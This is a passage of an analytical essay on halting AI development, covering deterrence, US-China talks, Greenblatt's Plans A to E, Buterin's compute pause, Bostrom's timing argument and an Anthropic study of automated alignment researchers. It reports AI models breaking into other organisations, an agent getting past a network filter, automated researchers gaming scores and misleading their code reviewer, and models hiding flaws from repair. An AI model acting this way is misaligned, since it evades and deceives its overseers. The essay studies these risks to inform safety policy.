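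Barnett and Scher point out that deterrence by sabotage also requires projects to be secure enough to keep criminals and terrorists out, but open enough for a rival state to watch and sabotage. Better protection against thieves would tend to weaken the deterrent. The victim could also learn from each attack how to block the next one.

If alignment is hard, a more basic problem is that deterrence gives states a reason to stop a rival from gaining an advantage, but not necessarily a reason to stop misaligned AI. Two countries that no longer feared each other could both build dangerous systems for profit. Barnett and Scher consider the scheme's stability uncertain, and note that the obvious improvements, such as monitoring agreements and limits on infrastructure, would make it resemble their off switch. It may be most useful as a stopgap that gives rivals a reason to negotiate an off switch.

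### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments a worldwide halt would need most, are discussing AI but have announced nothing close to a halt. In September 2026 the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported on 19 November that the two governments had not yet settled the details of their planned channel for AI incidents.

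Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that day. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). But Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

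The plan by Scher and colleagues starts with building confidence and making AI projects more transparent. Shared testing methods and an incident channel fit this first stage. The later stages require counting chips, limiting training and admitting inspectors, and the announced agreements include none of these.

Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The restrictions may lengthen the American lead, and so the time an American pause could gain. But they also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, and Barnett and Scher warn that a second supply chain would make chips harder to control. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

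In the earlier example of five uneven steps, keeping development halted had a 50% chance of success. That looks too high for a worldwide halt under present politics, though a frightening incident could change the politics quickly. Lowering the estimate to 20% would cut the chance that the whole switch works from about 10% to about 4%.

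## What the time gained is worth

A successful halt gives people time, but it reduces the risk only if they use that time well. What they can do depends on how much time they have.

Within days, a company can contain the damage and start to investigate. Fortune (2026) notes that Hugging Face had contained the July break-in and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests. A company can also revoke stolen passwords and warn others who might be affected. But the model is unchanged, so turning it back on would bring back the danger.

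Within months, a developer can try to repair the model. Over such a period, Anthropic partly explained why its models had broken into other organisations and improved its tests. It could not identify a single root cause, but it found that biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models and suspected that better training environments were responsible. Its checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe, so it added new tests, including a badly configured hacking exercise that a model cannot solve within the rules. Legislators move at a similar pace or slower. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee four months after it was introduced.

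If alignment is hard, solving it will probably take years, and so will agreeing on a lasting ban. The tamper-resistant chips that would make a ban easier to enforce could alone take three to seven years.

Some researchers hope months will often be enough. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues that developers who can't solve alignment could still catch and fix misalignment. They would test a model for warning signs and, if they found any, go back to an earlier step and try again. Anthropic expects a fairly small number of rounds to produce a model without warning signs, and it thinks such a model would very likely be aligned, though it isn't certain.

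The second expectation is more doubtful. Suppose each repair has a 60% chance of removing the flaw, a 10% chance of only teaching the model to hide it, and a 30% chance of changing nothing. The developer repeats the repair until the warning signs disappear, which takes 1.4 rounds on average. At that point there is a 14% chance that the flaw is still there but hidden. A better test could reduce that 14%, but extra months won't, because the developer sees nothing left to fix.

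### Five plans for different amounts of time

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out what people could do with different amounts of lead time. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research and one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He includes a fifth case, Plan E, in which hardly anyone is trying to reduce the risk.

| Plan | Who acts | Lead time | What they do with it |
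|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Concentrate on safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then quickly hand the problem over to AI systems |
| D | A small team in a company that mostly isn't interested | Very little | Spend limited compute on reducing the risk, and prepare a handover that is plausibly safe |
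| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Try to create the political will for a better plan |

He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. These are one researcher's judgements, though he has a good record. He came second among 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting contest, according to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

Plan A and Plan E differ in political will as well as time, so the 68-percentage-point difference in their risk can't be attributed to the ten extra years alone. Governments that could agree on a ten-year slowdown would probably also fund more research, share what they learned and enforce safety rules. Plan A's risk is about an eleventh of Plan E's. If the extra political will alone would cut the risk to a third of Plan E's, the extra time would only need to cut the remaining risk to a little over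 a quarter of its size.

Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, where company staff and leaders have the most influence. A company with a few months to spare must choose when to use them. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers pausing as soon as the company might be unable to control smarter systems. For Plan C, though, it favors accepting some risk of losing control early on to save more time for making the handover safe. Someone who thinks alignment is hard might object that a company can't safely hand over to systems it can't align, however many months it has saved.

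*AI 2040: Plan A* (Greenblatt and others, July 2026) develops the most ambitious option. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China, during which several companies would keep developing AI slowly. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040, after a decade of work on alignment. According to one participant in an online discussion of the plan, Greenblatt and others expect the treaty to collapse eventually, so they want to slow AI down only in ways that let alignment research outpace the rest of AI research. A slowdown that held back both equally would delay superintelligence but leave people just as unprepared for it. If a slowdown instead cut general AI research to a fifth of its usual speed and alignment research to half, people would do two and a half times as much alignment work for each step in capability.

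### A pause of one or two years

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes a much shorter delay. He generally prefers speeding up defensive technology to slowing down dangerous technology. He thinks delay has large downsides and that whoever cheats most will get ahead. He would first address AI risk through legal liability, including liability for the owners of equipment that an AI system takes over. If he became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

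The cut would use a stricter version of the renewable licences described earlier. Industrial AI chips would need three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The signatures would cover every chip or none, so nobody could quietly exempt a favoured company.

Buterin gives several reasons for building a way to pause AI hardware. People would want to slow down if near-superintelligent AI began to do things that risked a catastrophe, and until then the ability to pause would do developers little harm. Because the scheme applies only to industrial hardware and accepts that some compute will escape, it needs no spy chips in home laptops and no draconian measures against small countries.

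The pause lasts longer if the cut is larger. If efficiency triples each year, as assumed earlier, the gains would cancel out a 90% cut in about two years and a 99% cut in about four.

He also says a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. That seems too optimistic as a general rule. If a field had 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 people building frontier systems, moving a tenth of the builders into safety would double the number of safety researchers. That would help a lot, but it is far less than a hundredfold increase, and some experiments take months no matter how many people want the results. His comparison is more convincing for political decisions, which can take decades but can also be made in a weekend if people are frightened enough.

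### The same system, stopped and not stopped

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, shows what stopping a system might change. An American company called OpenBrain dominates the AI race, and its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and humanity eventually goes extinct. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. Humanity survives, though a small group ends up with an alarming amount of power.

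Both endings start from the same system and the same company, so together they clearly illustrate how a shutdown could matter. But they aren't evidence that a shutdown would work, because the authors decided what happened. They wrote the first ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular result. They found the second harder to write, and they explain in a footnote that they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. That aim is part of the reason the shutdown succeeds.

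A long story also depends on many things going as described, and their probabilities multiply as they do for the five steps of a shutdown. Readers tend to find a more detailed story more believable, although every added detail makes it less likely.

The AI Futures Project's later work shows how much the result depends on the starting assumptions. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two rivals only one month behind, and also changes how Agent-4 resists. With a lead that short, even a perfect shutdown of Agent-4 would gain OpenBrain only a month.

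### When a halt is worth most

A simple formula shows how the value of a halt depends on the difficulty of alignment. Let *R* be the risk of catastrophe if development doesn't stop, and *T* the length of the halt in years. The risk after the halt is *R* × exp(−*T*/τ), where τ (tau) is the number of years of research it takes to cut the risk to about 37% of what it was. The numbers below are all invented and assume a five-year halt.

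| Alignment is | *R* | τ | Risk after the halt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 2 years | 0.4% | About 5 points |
| Hard but solvable | 50% | 2 years | 4% | About 46 points |
| Nearly unsolvable | 50% | 50 years | 45% | About 5 points |

A temporary halt is worth most when alignment is moderately difficult, because the danger is large but people can learn to deal with it in the time available. The halt gains little if alignment is easy, because the risk was already small, or if it is nearly unsolvable, because five years of research barely helps. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* points out that if powerful AI is coming soon, a global moratorium would also reduce the risks of misuse, social instability and war, even if alignment turned out to be manageable.

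In the hard but solvable case, the first year of the halt removes about 20 points of risk and the fifth removes fewer than 3. A two-year halt like Buterin's would remove about 32 points, more than two thirds of what a five-year halt would remove. Even a halt that ended early would therefore have much of the benefit.

The value of the time gained depends on the shape of the curve, though. Under the formula, researchers have the same chance of finding a solution every year, about 39% when τ is two years. If they needed three years just to develop the right tests, a two-year halt might achieve almost nothing, and most of the benefit would come in the fourth and fifth years.

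In the nearly unsolvable case, a short halt only postpones the problem. Bringing the risk down from 50% to 5% would take a halt of about 115 years. Even an imperfect open-ended halt would do better than a short one. If it had a 2% chance of breaking down each year, researchers would have roughly an even chance of finding a solution first, which would cut the risk by about 25 percentage points. With a 10% annual chance, the reduction would be about 8 points. If no solution exists, only a ban that never breaks down will prevent the catastrophe.

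Nobody knows which case is real. Someone who thinks the two harder cases are equally likely should expect a five-year halt to remove about 25 points of risk, which is half of it. So the 70% chance of using the time well, in the earlier example of five uneven steps, would fall to about 50%.

The halt would also help people find out which case they were in. If five years of serious work produced no solution, the chance that alignment was hard but solvable would fall from 50% to about 8%. Governments would then have much better grounds for a lasting ban than at the start. They would need to keep the halt going while they negotiated the ban, so there is reason not to fix the end date in advance.

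### Does safety research need dangerous systems?

A common objection to an early halt is that researchers can't learn to align a system that doesn't exist. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes a version of this argument. Until the most capable systems exist, researchers have to work on weaker ones and hope that their methods carry over. Once they have the real system, they can run it under restrictions, look for ways it fails and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". He expects progress to be fastest in the first weeks or months, continue at a good pace for about a year, and then slow as researchers run out of easier problems.

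If Bostrom is right, the timing of a halt matters as much as its length. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year before the dangerous system exists, and half of it in the first six months afterwards. Three years of early work would reduce a 50% risk to about 36%, while six months of later work would reduce it to 25%. Bostrom concludes that in many cases developers should be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they have the system and then pausing before they release it.

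This advice assumes that developers can stop at the right moment and keep the system contained while they study it. If alignment is hard, the system they most want to study is also the one most likely to deceive them or escape, and a race between developers leaves little time to pause. A company that went a few months past the last safe stopping point would not benefit from the time gained.

The developer in the opening case is in a better position than someone who halts years earlier because it already has a misaligned model on its servers. It can look for the flaw in the weights without running the model, or run it briefly in isolation. A halt after a shutdown could therefore include some of Bostrom's windfall. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets people keep using older models, so researchers would still have systems to work on. But they wouldn't have the next generation of models,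 and methods that work on today's models might fail on those.

### Can existing AI do the research?

If existing AI systems can do much of the safety research, a short halt could be worth many ordinary years. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI can do such research in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and seeking power, in small open models with 2 to 7 billion weights.

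Five automated researchers worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and saw the model's score on several benchmarks. They shared results and built on one another's methods. A separate program checked their code for shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each problem to test whether an improvement was real.

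The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas. On all seven problems the researchers tackled, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after about six hours on average. Anthropic reports that the automated method for deception closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the human researchers. Giving the automated researchers a human idea to start from made no difference.

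Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people was uneven. The human researchers spent up to eight hours on a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The corrected models may also have become slightly less useful. Their instruction-following scores fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and the study could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

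A second experiment came closer to what a halt would require, because the researcher, Claude Sonnet 5, was slightly weaker than the model it had to align. It worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Its best result scored 65% on an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training.

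This kind of research is cheap. The automated researchers cost about $4 an hour each, so running five for 48 hours would cost less than $1,000. The first experiment tried 1,601 methods, and training would take one chip about a month at half an hour per method. Even a severe limit on compute would leave room for a lot of this research if the AI models doing it could still run. Buterin's switch might prevent that, since it would turn off all industrial AI chips or none. A halt designed to use automated researchers would have to stop new training but leave some data centres running existing models.

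The bigger doubt is whether these results apply to the problems that make alignment hard. Each misbehaviour in the study already had a public benchmark, so the automated researchers could see whether they were making progress. They would have no such measure for a dangerous flaw that was new or had never appeared in weaker models. Chen and colleagues also warn that some failures may show up only after days of work by an AI agent, which would make each experiment slow. They did not test whether the improvements survived a lot of further training. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the harder problem of how people can oversee models smarter than they are, which no simple score can settle.

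Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating by the automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the researcher re-ran the same method hoping for a lucky score, but in 8 it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods the study reported as its best came from cheating. That is reassuring about these models, which weren't trying hard to avoid detection. But the harder alignment is, the less people can trust AI to solve it for them, because a misaligned researcher might try harder to avoid detection and could plant a flaw in the next model that its supervisors would miss.

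Automation also speeds up research less if some of the work still needs human judgement. Suppose AI makes the measurable part of alignment research ten times faster. If that part is 80% of the work, research as a whole goes about 3.6 times faster, and a five-year halt produces as much as about 18 years of ordinary research. If it is only 30% of the work, the halt produces as much as about 7 years.

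One worry Chen and colleagues raise is that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on it is harder to get. A halt would also remove this worry, because alignment could catch up while capability stood still.

### Using a pause or waiting it out

The company pauses of 2026 are mixed evidence about whether institutions would use the time gained. OpenAI tightened its controls during its August pauses, but another agent got past a network filter in September. Anthropic added tests and also looked for causes. The companies did work during these pauses, but mostly on things that can be done in weeks, such as better monitoring.

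A longer halt would create different incentives. If it ended on a fixed date, a company could collect chips, keep its engineers busy with permitted work and wait. If it ended only when developers could show that their systems were safe, they would have a strong reason to fund safety research, but also a reason to choose easy tests or train their models to pass them. An independent body would therefore have to set the tests and keep some of them secret, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden benchmarks.

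Political attention may fade too. People would be most willing to fund research and accept restrictions just after a frightening incident, and a successful halt would produce years without one. On the numbers used above for the hard but solvable case, most of the benefit comes early, so fading attention would matter much less than if alignment took decades.

### What delay costs

Bostrom's paper is mainly about the harm done by delaying superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might be able to cure most of the diseases that kill them. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

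His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

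People can also wait while the risk falls, and Bostrom uses more detailed models to estimate the best time to launch. The longest delays are best when safety progress is moderate, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and pointless if it is very slow. This pattern resembles the one in the table above. With his basic assumptions, the best delay would be about two months in the easy case, nearly five years in the hard but solvable case, and zero in the nearly unsolvable case, even though launching at once would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone.

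That last result depends heavily on how he models death. He assumes a constant death rate that gives people 40 more years on average, so 2.5% of them die each year. The world's actual death rate is only about 0.8% a year, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are not yet old. In the nearly unsolvable case, waiting a year reduces the risk of catastrophe by about 1 percentage point. If half of the people who die during that year would have survived a launch, the wait loses 1.25 points at the 2.5% death rate, which is more than it gains, but only 0.4 points at the 0.8% rate. Using the lower rate undermines the case for launching immediately, but it doesn't justify waiting forever, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged.

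The more important limitation is that Bostrom counts only people alive now. An existential catastrophe would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing, or from having a good future, and on many moral views that is most of what makes it so bad. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but set this aside for future work that may never get done. Replying to readers, he says he would not argue that the paper's perspective is correct or the one he would endorse overall. One reader pointed out that living people also care about their children and don't want the world to end. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours a longer wait, but added that concern for ageing parents favours a shorter one.

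Bostrom's argument still matters to anyone who rejects that perspective, because it explains why some people will oppose a long halt even if they accept that the danger is real. He points out that someone who is old or seriously ill has much more to lose from a ten-year delay than a healthy 25-year-old. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, takes from the paper that pausing might make sense at the very end of development but is risky. Bostrom also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. One example would be a pause that let chips pile up and then collapsed into a race.

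What people lose by waiting depends on what the halt forbids. Barnett and Scher would let narrow medical AI continue, which might bring some of the benefits Bostrom describes. Bostrom says it might make sense to wait as long as 50 years if it became clear that the rate of ageing would soon fall by 90% without superintelligence. People could also lose less from a slowdown than from a full stop. In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox say that economic growth would still be very rapid under *AI 2040: Plan A*. That makes a slowdown easier to accept, but systems powerful enough to produce such growth could also be dangerous if nobody knows how to align them.
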